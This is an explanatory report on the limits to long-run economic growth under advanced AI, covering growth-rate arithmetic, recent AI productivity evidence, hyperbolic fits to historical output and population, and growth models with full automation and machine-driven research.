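# Upper bounds on long-run economic growth under advanced AI

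## What would count as an upper bound on economic growth?

An upper bound on economic growth is a limit on how fast an economy can grow or how large it can become. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and at that rate most such limits are many centuries away. But many economic models predict that growth would be ten or more times faster if advanced AI let machines do all the work that people do. An economy that doubled every year or two would reach limits set by energy, heat, matter and the speed of light within a century or two.

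Writers often mean different things by a limit on economic growth. The claims that output cannot double in a month and that it cannot keep growing for ten thousand years are both upper bounds, but neither implies the other.

### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Arguments about limits concern real growth, which excludes the effect of rising prices. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars but 4.3% in real terms, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Statisticians adjust for rising prices by comparing like goods across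 years, which gets harder as the goods change.

There are two common ways to state a growth rate. The annual rate compares one year's output with the previous year's. The continuous rate, usually written g, treats growth as compounding at every instant, so an economy of size Y₀ reaches Y₀ × e^(gt) after t years. The two are nearly equal when growth is slow but differ widely when it is fast. Annual growth of 3% is a continuous rate of 0.0296 a year, but a continuous rate of 0.59 a year is annual growth of about 80%, because e^0.59 is about 1.80.

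Doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. At 0.59 a year, output doubles in 14 months. Mistaking that rate for annual growth of 59% would give the wrong answer of 18 months.

The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% for 2026, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (ABC News, 2026). At 3.1%, output doubles in about 23 years. The IMF expects 2.3% for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, and 7% for India, the fastest-growing major economy, a rate that would double India's output in about ten years. Output per person in the leading economies has risen steadily since 1900, by about 2% a year, according to Davidson's (2021) report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Gross world product (GWP) grows somewhat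 faster because population rises and poorer countries catch up.

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of GWP above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter test that requires real GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output by 30% and it then grew by 35%, growth would pass Davidson's threshold even though the world was still poorer than before. They also require that statistical agencies measure output at least as well as they do today, so that a bookkeeping error could not meet the test. Neither definition specifies how long the growth must last.

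Full automation means that machines can do every task people are paid for, at a competitive cost. If a robot can cook dinner but costs far more than a human cook, the cook stays employed. Full automation is central to the debate because investors can't order more people the way they order more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu describe sufficiently capable AI as an accumulable substitute for labor, meaning one that an economy can increase by reinvesting its output. The economy would then use its output to build more computers and robots, which would do the work of people and produce more output.

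### Rate, level and duration

A rate ceiling limits how fast output can grow. It might come from the time a set of factories takes to build a second set, or from the time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. A level ceiling limits how large yearly output can ever become. It might come from the amount of energy people can use on Earth before waste heat makes the planet too hot.

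Neither of these ceilings can be worked out from the other. If growth could never exceed 5% a year but the level of output had no ceiling, an economy could grow forever and eventually pass any given size. If output could never exceed a million times today's level but the growth rate had no ceiling, the economy might reach that limit in a decade or never reach it. The claim that nothing grows forever in a finite world is about the level. It is a weak objection to a few decades of very fast growth, because output could grow 30% a year for more than fifty years before reaching a million times today's level.

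How long a given rate can last is a separate quantity, and it follows from the level ceiling and the rate together. If output starts at Y₀, grows at the continuous rate g and cannot exceed Y_max, then the time left is

T = ln(Y_max / Y₀) / g

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times larger the economy could still become. The table applies the formula to three growth rates.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after 100 years, as a multiple of today's | Years to reach a ceiling a trillion times today's output | Extra years if that ceiling is 1,000 times higher |
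|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | about 7 | 1,395 | 349 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | about 14,000 | 290 | 72 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion | 105 | 26 |

Output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900. After a century of 30% annual growth, the world economy would produce as much every eighth of a millisecond as it now produces in a year. That is hard to take seriously, and it is the main reason that people who consider 30% growth possible still need to ask when it would stop.

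The result in the last column is more surprising. Suppose one physicist puts the level ceiling at a trillion times today's output and another puts it a thousand times higher. At 30% growth, the economy would reach the higher ceiling 26 years after the lower one. If output doubled every year, the gap would be ten years. At 2% growth it would be 349 years, which is a long time but only a quarter of the time needed to reach the lower ceiling. Multiplying the ceiling by a given factor adds a fixed number of doublings, and a fast-growing economy completes them quickly.

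Errors in the growth rate change the estimate of when growth must end much more than errors in the ceiling do. Halving the continuous rate doubles the time left, whatever the ceiling, so whether the economy would grow at 10% or 30% matters more than whether the ceiling is off by a factor of a thousand.

The formula assumes that the growth rate stays constant until the economy reaches the ceiling, whereas a real economy would probably slow down as energy or materials became scarce. T is best read as the longest time that growth could continue at the given rate. If growth sped up, the economy would reach the ceiling sooner. The formula also leaves out the step from physical limits to economic ones. Physical limits apply to energy and matter, so turning them into a ceiling on output requires an assumption about how much value people can get from each unit of energy.

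The difference between levels and rates also matters for arguments that growth will stay slow. Some economists argue that a few tasks which machines cannot do would hold back the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such bottlenecks often still permit a large one-time rise in the level of output, and that a large rise in a short enough period is fast growth. If output rises tenfold and then stops rising, the increase amounts to less than 5% a year if it takes fifty years, but 33% a year if it takes eight, which meets the definition of explosive growth. A cap on the total gain from automation therefore caps the growth rate only if there is also a reason why automation must be slow.

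### What is possible and what is expected

People who say that an economy "cannot" grow faster than some rate may mean that physical law rules it out, whatever technology anyone invents. They may instead mean that an economy with particular production methods could not grow faster even if it reinvested everything it made. Or they may mean that they do not expect faster growth, given how governments, companies and voters behave.

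If physical law rules out a doubling time of one day, any forecast that includes one is wrong. The reverse inference does not hold. Even a well-founded forecast of 3% growth for the rest of the century is not evidence that physical law rules out 30%. Showing that an economy could double every year also does not make it likely that one will.

Estimates of what an automated economy could do put a lower bound on the maximum growth rate. If an engineer showed that robots and factories could double in number every year using known methods, the maximum would have to be at least that high, but better methods might allow faster growth. An upper bound, such as one based on physical limits, has to cover all possible methods, and it may be far above any achievable rate.

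Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labor on most or all tasks. But they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, partly because regulation could hold AI back and partly because the forecast applies the models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Davidson similarly calls explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain" and considers stagnation plausible too.

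Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that critics who appeal to physical limits or scarce resources seldom give convincing numbers for them. The complaint is fair, because everyone agrees that growth has some limit, and the useful question is whether that limit is 5% a year, 50% or 5,000%. A limit of 5,000% would be no reason to doubt a prediction of 30%.

### The effect of AI on growth so far

In the official statistics, AI has so far contributed to growth mainly through building and equipping data centers. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up the contributions to US growth from software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment. They then adjusted for trade, since a chip made abroad is part of another country's output. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 through the first quarter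 of 2026, but in quarters when imports jumped, they canceled much of that contribution. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about which spending to count as AI and how much of it went to imports.

Investment of this kind raises GDP while construction continues. A lasting increase in growth would have to come from productivity, meaning output per hour of work, and evidence of such a gain is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the paper attributes the pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

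They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before an unusually strong third quarter. Productivity in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter, the most since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics [BLS], 2026). But one quarter is a poor guide to a trend. Annualized US GDP growth rose from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% a few months later, then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year, according to figures charted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3% between its first and second releases. BLS puts productivity growth over the year to that quarter at 2.4%. Since late 2019, productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but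 close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

Experiments on individual tasks consistently find that AI tools make workers more productive. Soto and colleagues looked for the same gains across whole industries, sorting them by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trend in each group has been fairly steady over time, so there is little sign of a new effect from AI. One explanation they offer is that a programmer who writes code 10% faster does not make a firm 10% more productive if the delays lie elsewhere. Another is that firms still use the technology lightly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

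Part of AI's effect may also go unmeasured. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers have to infer its influence, and their estimates depend on the method. In the main model of the BEA working paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. Services are also hard to measure because statisticians often infer their output from revenue, so a fall in price can distort the measured quantity.

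Even with a generous allowance for unmeasured output, growth would be far below 30%. But this is weak evidence about how fast a fully automated economy could grow, since most firms still make little or no use of AI. Soto and colleagues note that measured productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. Carollo and colleagues find little effect in the data so far, but think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity.

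## What happens if the historical growth trend is simply extended?

A few years of data on AI are a poor guide to how fast an economy could ever grow, so several researchers have used the longest available record. Over thousands of years, world population and output grew faster as they became larger. If that pattern continued, output would become infinite, in this century according to most of the calculations.

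### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and looked for the curve that came closest to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. They called that date, Friday, 13 November 2026, doomsday. The curve typically differed from the historical estimates by only about 7%. They also calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

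According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted governments to hold the average family to a little above two children.

For about three decades the population kept pace with the formula. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date. It then fell behind, and at the start of 2020 it was nearly 8 billion, while the formula gives about 27 billion. The formula also implies annual growth of 14% at that point. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Open Philanthropy.

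The formula failed because of the demographic transition. As a country develops, death rates fall first and the population surges. Birth rates fall later, as families choose to have fewer children. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites UN figures showing that women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he mentions is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents put more into each child and had fewer of them. For most of history, a more productive society fed more children and grew faster, but this stopped being true once richer people began to have smaller families.

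The historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast half a century before von Foerster. From the rate at which coal extraction doubled, he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

### Why growth that rises with size reaches infinity

An economy that grows by 3% every year gets very large but is finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth is different, because the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. The simplest rule of this kind is

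growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is one, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose that B is one and the economy now grows by 1% a year. It takes 50 years to double. By then it is growing by 2% a year, so the next doubling takes 25 years, and the one after that takes 12.5. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to exactly 100 years, so the economy doubles infinitely many times in a century.

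The general result takes one step of calculus. The rule says that dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

When B is one, the left side is the reciprocal of the economy's size. It falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and a reciprocal of zero means infinite size. This happens at the date T = 1 / (sB × y₀^B), the finite-time singularity. Rewriting the equation in terms of T gives the hyperbola:

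y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Von Foerster's curve has this form, with B very close to 1. Any positive B leads to a singularity, though a smaller B delays it. The time until the singularity is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). At 3% growth, that is 33 years if B is 1 and 67 years if B is 0.5. No real economy can be infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then.

Economists usually explain a positive B by the way ideas spread. Every farmer can use the idea of a plow at the same time, which isn't true of a single plow. A larger population has more people to think of ideas, and each idea then helps more people. In a simple example from Open Philanthropy, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labor, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling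 the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Every input has now tripled, so output grows ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

### Fitting all of history

The economist Michael Kremer tested this idea in 1993 on population estimates going back a million years. As Roodman describes the work, Kremer assumed that for most of history people lived near subsistence and extra output went into supporting more people, so population could stand in for output. He compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the start. With data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, and another version gave 1.03. The growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population, as von Foerster's formula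 implies. But births began to fall worldwide soon after 1960.

In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted versions of the hyperbola to population and output. They did not take the infinity literally, but thought that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Roodman notes that papers of this type did not describe their methods precisely and apparently gave no standard errors, which makes it hard to know how reliable their singularity dates were.

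Roodman's study is the most careful of these exercises. His series for gross world product (GWP) starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

A plague or an early invention changes what comes after it, but most earlier researchers drew a smooth curve through the data and treated every deviation as noise with no later consequences. Roodman added a random shock at every instant. A lucky shock raises output, which raises later growth. When he simulated history many times from the same starting point, some runs took off thousands of years before others. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that no singularity ever comes, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity possible but not certain. The median date is 2047, with a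 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

That range covers only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right and the data are suitable. Changing the data moves the date much further.

| Data that Roodman fitted | Median singularity date |
|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2073 |
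| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| His preferred version, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative GWP series by Brad De Long, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
| Output per person in France | 2065 |

One of these dates has already passed. Adding 19 years of data moved the projected singularity from 2031 to 2047, so over those 19 years it came only three years closer.

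In Roodman's preferred version of the fitted equation, B is 0.55, and expected growth at the world economy's 2019 size is about 7% a year. Actual growth that year was 2.9%. If the economy started from that actual rate and growth accelerated with the same B, the singularity would come around 2081.

Roodman tested his own model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where the next figure fell among the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been persistently low. If the shocks were independent, high and low figures would not come in runs. He concludes that 19th-century growth broke with earlier history, and that a single equation with random shocks does not fully account for it.

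### Growth as a sequence of eras

If the Industrial Revolution was a break, a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, might describe growth better. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits world output over two million years this way. His preferred model combines three exponential curves and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. Its average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola he could find, which reached infinity in 2004.

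| Era | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson then asks what would happen if another transition brought a similar speed-up. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. Several methods of estimating when the next era might begin give dates between 2067 and 2120, though another gives 1976 or 1996.

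The close agreement among the three figures is limited evidence, because only two of them come from changes in the human economy. The third compares the spread of early humans with the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years, and brain size doesn't measure economic output. Two transitions are too few to show how much the speed-up varies from one to the next, or whether there will be another. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days.

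The forecast also depends on how he combines the curves. In a simpler model, he added four exponentials with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but applying the same reasoning to it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial era, which means growth of about 12% a year. He put the actual doubling time around 2000 at about 15 years, and explained the gap by arguing that the transition to industry was still only half complete. Growth has not moved toward his estimate since he wrote, and the doubling time is now about 23 years.

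He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler one forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the one he prefers forecast 22-fold growth. In his data, output grew 37-fold. This test is better evidence than a good fit alone, but he chose both types of model after seeing how the century turned out.

### Curves that agree on the past

World population gives a small example of how little a good fit can reveal about the future. In Roodman's series it was 1.56 billion in 1900, 1.86 billion in 1920, 2.30 billion in 1940 and 3.04 billion in 1960. Three quite different curves pass within 1% of all four points. With t as the number of years since 1900, and population in billions, they are:

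- a hyperbola, 193.2 / (123.7 − t)
- an exponential curve on top of a constant, 1.09 + 0.476 × 1.6^(t/20)
- an S-curve on top of a constant, 1.2 + 9 / (1 + 23.5 × 0.549^(t/20))

| | Largest error, 1900–1960 | 2000 | 2020 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 0.4% | 8.1 billion | 52 billion | none (infinite in 2023) |
| Exponential plus constant | 0.6% | 6.1 billion | 9.1 billion | 17 billion |
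| S-curve plus constant | 0.8% | 5.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Actual population | | 6.1 billion | 7.8 billion | |

The hyperbola fits the four points best but gives by far the worst forecast. The exponential curve was almost exactly right for 2000 but more than a billion too high for 2020. The S-curve was too low in both years. In 1960, information about birth rates would have been more useful than any comparison of how well the curves fit.

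Longer datasets reduce this problem but do not remove it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust von Foerster's formula, notes that the historical population figures also fit reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17 and a singularity around 2100, more than 70 years after his original date of 2026.

S-curves, which level off, are not necessarily safer. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that about 92% of Americans now use it. Modis had the advantage of a known maximum, since no more than 100% of people can be online, whereas forecasters of world output do not know its maximum.

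### How good the old figures are

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a rough population figure by a guess at income per person. The population estimates draw on ancient censuses and on how many people a given kind of farming could support. They seldom differ by more than 30%, but Roodman warns that they are not independent, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

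For income, Roodman uses economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and assumes a subsistence level of $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. To fill the gaps, he assumes income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land. The assumption also builds in some of the relationship between size and prosperity that the hyperbola is supposed to reveal.

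De Long's series, which Hanson used, has other problems. De Long inferred ancient incomes from the relationship between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries, when that relationship was changing. He also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better goods. He made no such allowance for earlier centuries, which makes the recent acceleration look sharper.

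The figures for the hunting era are weaker still. Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE. One was half a million people about 750,000 years ago, but Roodman found that the area and population density in the original source multiply to almost ten million, so the half million appears to be an arithmetic mistake. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson agrees that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

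The table shows average growth in each period, calculated from Roodman's series.

| Period | Average growth of GWP per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.8% |
| 1970–2019 | 3.4% |

Growth clearly sped up over the whole period, but not steadily. It was slower in the first millennium CE than in the thousand years before, and it has been slower since 1970 than in the two decades before that. Most of the increase in the growth rate came after 1700. The increase between 1000 BCE and 1700 was small enough that data errors could account for it. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for population in the year 1. If output in that year was 75% higher than Roodman's figure,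 growth over the preceding millennium was 0.18% a year, about the same as between 1500 and 1700.

Ben Garfinkel's main criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is similar. He argues that Kremer's regressions show only that population growth has increased, which was already known. A few observations from the industrial era are enough to produce that result, so the regressions can't distinguish a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years from a long period of slow, irregular growth followed by one large jump. Garfinkel also doubts that the data are good enough to show whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He cites radiocarbon research suggesting that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions.

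Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size, meaning that B equals one, but any positive B leads to a singularity. He added that Kremer had also checked whether his model's errors looked random, a test that a badly wrong model would usually fail. Roodman also argued that a series of sudden jumps need not be more reassuring. If each of Hanson's eras is over a hundred times faster than the one before, the era after next could begin within days of the next one and double output in seconds.

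Roodman conceded that growth may well have come in episodes, that the episodes may all be in the past, and that with data this bad, sophisticated statistics may be no better than informal argument. He tested his result by raising or lowering all the early figures by the full margin of error, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures together, so it doesn't check whether errors at particular dates created or hid a jump.

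Among the alternatives to the hyperbola, Garfinkel tentatively favors the view that growth within each era was too irregular to follow any neat curve, but stayed below a rough maximum that the era's way of life allowed. If so, farming societies had a limit on their growth rate that industry removed, and the old data would be of little use for estimating the ceiling on an economy that runs on different technology.

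### A century of steady growth at the frontier

The most reliable data suggest otherwise. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman, and by close to 2% since 1900. Growth in the leading economies matters most for long-run forecasts because the other sources of world growth are running out. Poorer countries can catch up only once, and population growth is slowing.

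The steady growth rate is hard to reconcile with hyperbolic growth. GWP was 27 times as large in 2019 as in 1913. With B at 0.55, growth should have become about six times faster. World growth has risen much less since the decades before 1913, and growth in American income per person has hardly changed.

Davidson argues that the demographic transition explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Then richer societies began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Machinery and technology kept growing, but not enough to speed up growth without a matching increase in labor. Countries kept adding researchers, but each improvement in technology took more research than the last. These two trends roughly canceled out, so growth stayed steady.

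On this account, income growth should slow if the number of researchers grows more slowly as the population levels off. Roodman is less sure that anyone has explained the steady rate. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The standard growth models produce a constant rate only because economists assume one. He thinks the last two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. He takes the singularity in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could collapse as well as boom.

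There is no agreed way to weigh the trend in ten thousand years of poor data against the trend in 150 years of good data, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls it unclear which deserves more attention. Davidson gives the recent trend more weight for the next few years and the older one more weight as the forecast gets longer. This is a reasonable starting point, but 2047 is close enough for the recent trend to count heavily, and world growth would have to rise very quickly to make that date plausible.

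The stronger argument for acceleration is that AI could restart the feedback that Davidson thinks ended around 1880. If AI could do the work of people, including research, more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas, but the new workers would be computers and robots rather than people.

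## Do growth models with full automation contain a ceiling?

Under full automation, output could be reinvested both in more machines and in research that makes each machine more productive. In standard growth models, growth that comes only from adding machines has a maximum rate. Once machines also do the research, many of the models have no maximum rate, and some predict infinite output at a finite date.

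### Machines that build machines

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. One of the most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is yearly output, K is capital (machinery, buildings and equipment), L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, about a third today. The exponents on capital and labor add to one, so doubling both doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there are no extra workers to run the extra machines.

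These diminishing returns stop any growth that relies on investment alone. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. If people invested everything they produced, capital would at first grow by 28% a year. But by the time the capital stock had grown 17-fold, output would be only 2.6 times as large, and all of it would go to replacing worn-out capital. Growth would then end unless technology improved or the workforce grew.

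If machines can do everything that workers do, more capital also means more labor, and output becomes proportional to capital: Y = A × K. Here A is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in 2025, describe it as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. Each year the economy adds s × Y of new capital, where s is the share of output that it reinvests, and loses δ × K to wear, where δ is the depreciation rate. Dividing by K gives

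growth rate = s × A − δ

With capital worth three years of output, A is one third. The table keeps depreciation at 5%.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| 75% | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 100% | 28.3% | 2.8 years |

In this model, a saving rate of 25%, which is close to today's, gives a growth rate close to today's. Replacing workers with machines would therefore not speed up growth on its own. But it would mean that saving more raises growth permanently instead of for a few decades.

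The maximum of 28% is just short of explosive growth only because the table assumes that new machines start work the year after people pay for them. If they started at once, the same figures would compound to 33% a year.

No economy would reinvest everything, since the owners of the machines would want to consume something. How much they would save depends on how patient they are and how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. In the standard model of saving, consumption grows at

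(return on capital − rate of impatience) / η

where a higher η means that people care less about getting richer still. With a return of 28%, impatience of 2% a year and η equal to 2, growth would be 13% a year and people would save about 55% of output. With η equal to 1, growth would be 26%.

The value of A is a larger source of doubt. Capital is worth three years of output today, but people do much of the work. A fully automated economy would have to spend part of its capital on robots and computers to replace them. Trammell and Korinek give a model in which the economy divides its capital between ordinary equipment and robots. With today's technology and the figures above, the maximum growth rate depends heavily on what it costs to build a machine that can replace one worker:

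| Cost of a machine that replaces one worker | Maximum growth per year |
|---|---|
| Five years of the worker's output | 7.5% |
| One year of the worker's output | 32% |
| A tenth of a year of the worker's output | 165% |

The capital-only model contains a ceiling on the growth rate, but calculating it requires engineering data on how much a machine costs, how much it produces and how soon it wears out.

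The ceiling also rises if technology improves. Suppose that output per unit of capital grows by 1% a year for reasons outside the model. After 70 years it has doubled, and the maximum growth rate has gone from 28% to 62%. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, although output is finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek show that people would not stop this by saving less as they got richer, unless η rose fast enough with their wealth.

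Adding a fixed resource, such as land, to these models brings back diminishing returns and makes the growth rate finite, though still high. If landowners receive a constant share of income and machinery is the only other input, growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share. Natural resources now account for less than 5% of income. With a share of 5%, technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy where labor is also fixed.

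A resource that nothing can replace would hold output back much more. As machines multiplied, the resource would take a growing share of income, and eventually output could grow only as fast as people learned to use it more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is close, noting that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground.

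### Machines that produce ideas

So far technology has improved at a pace set from outside. To explain that pace, most recent models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

L is now the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

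With a fixed number of researchers, the right side shrinks as A rises, and progress slows. Progress is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, which happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about one third in 2020, so the number of researchers must grow about 3% a year for technology to grow 1% a year.

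Now let machines do the research, so that K replaces L in the equation. Unlike the number of people, K rises with output. If production still follows the Cobb-Douglas function, with a fixed number of people doing the rest of the work, capital grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the idea equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever the exponent is positive:

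λ / (1 − α) > β

The same condition can be written as α > 1 − λ/β. With Bloom's estimate, capital's share of production, α, must exceed two thirds. It is about one third now, so growth would not become hyperbolic if AI automated only research. But as machines take over production too, α approaches one, while the right side of the condition stays below one. Under full automation, the condition therefore holds however steeply the returns to research diminish.

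*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which growing stocks of data and capital let machines do more and more of the work. If output is roughly proportional to capital, and productivity rises as any positive power of output, however small, output becomes infinite in finite time. For an economy already growing by 30% a year, this takes about 33 years if the power is 0.1 and about 330 years if it is 0.01.

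If AI automates research but production still needs people, whether growth becomes hyperbolic depends on the ratio λ/β. When machines are useless without people to work alongside them, the capital stock can grow only in step with technology, and the condition for hyperbolic growth tightens to λ > β. Trammell and Korinek collected several estimates of the ratio, including those by Ekerdt and Wu and by Eth and Davidson.

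| Field and source | λ/β | Is automating research alone enough for hyperbolic growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (Bloom and colleagues) | about 1/3 | No |
| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in average ability as more people became researchers (Ekerdt and Wu) | about 3/5 | No |
| Efficiency of AI software (Eth and Davidson) | above 1 | Yes |
| Semiconductors (Bloom and colleagues) | about 5 | Yes |

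The last two estimates assume that the field's progress comes entirely from its own research. If chip designers have relied on advances in materials and optics, for instance, the ratio overstates how productive their own research has been.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the software case, in which the number of computers and people is fixed. In this model, AI progress accelerates without end only if AI improves fast enough in both efficiency, meaning it needs less computing power for the tasks it can already do, and capability, meaning it learns to do the remaining research tasks. Efficiency gains alone leave human researchers as the bottleneck, and new capabilities alone spread the same computers over more tasks.

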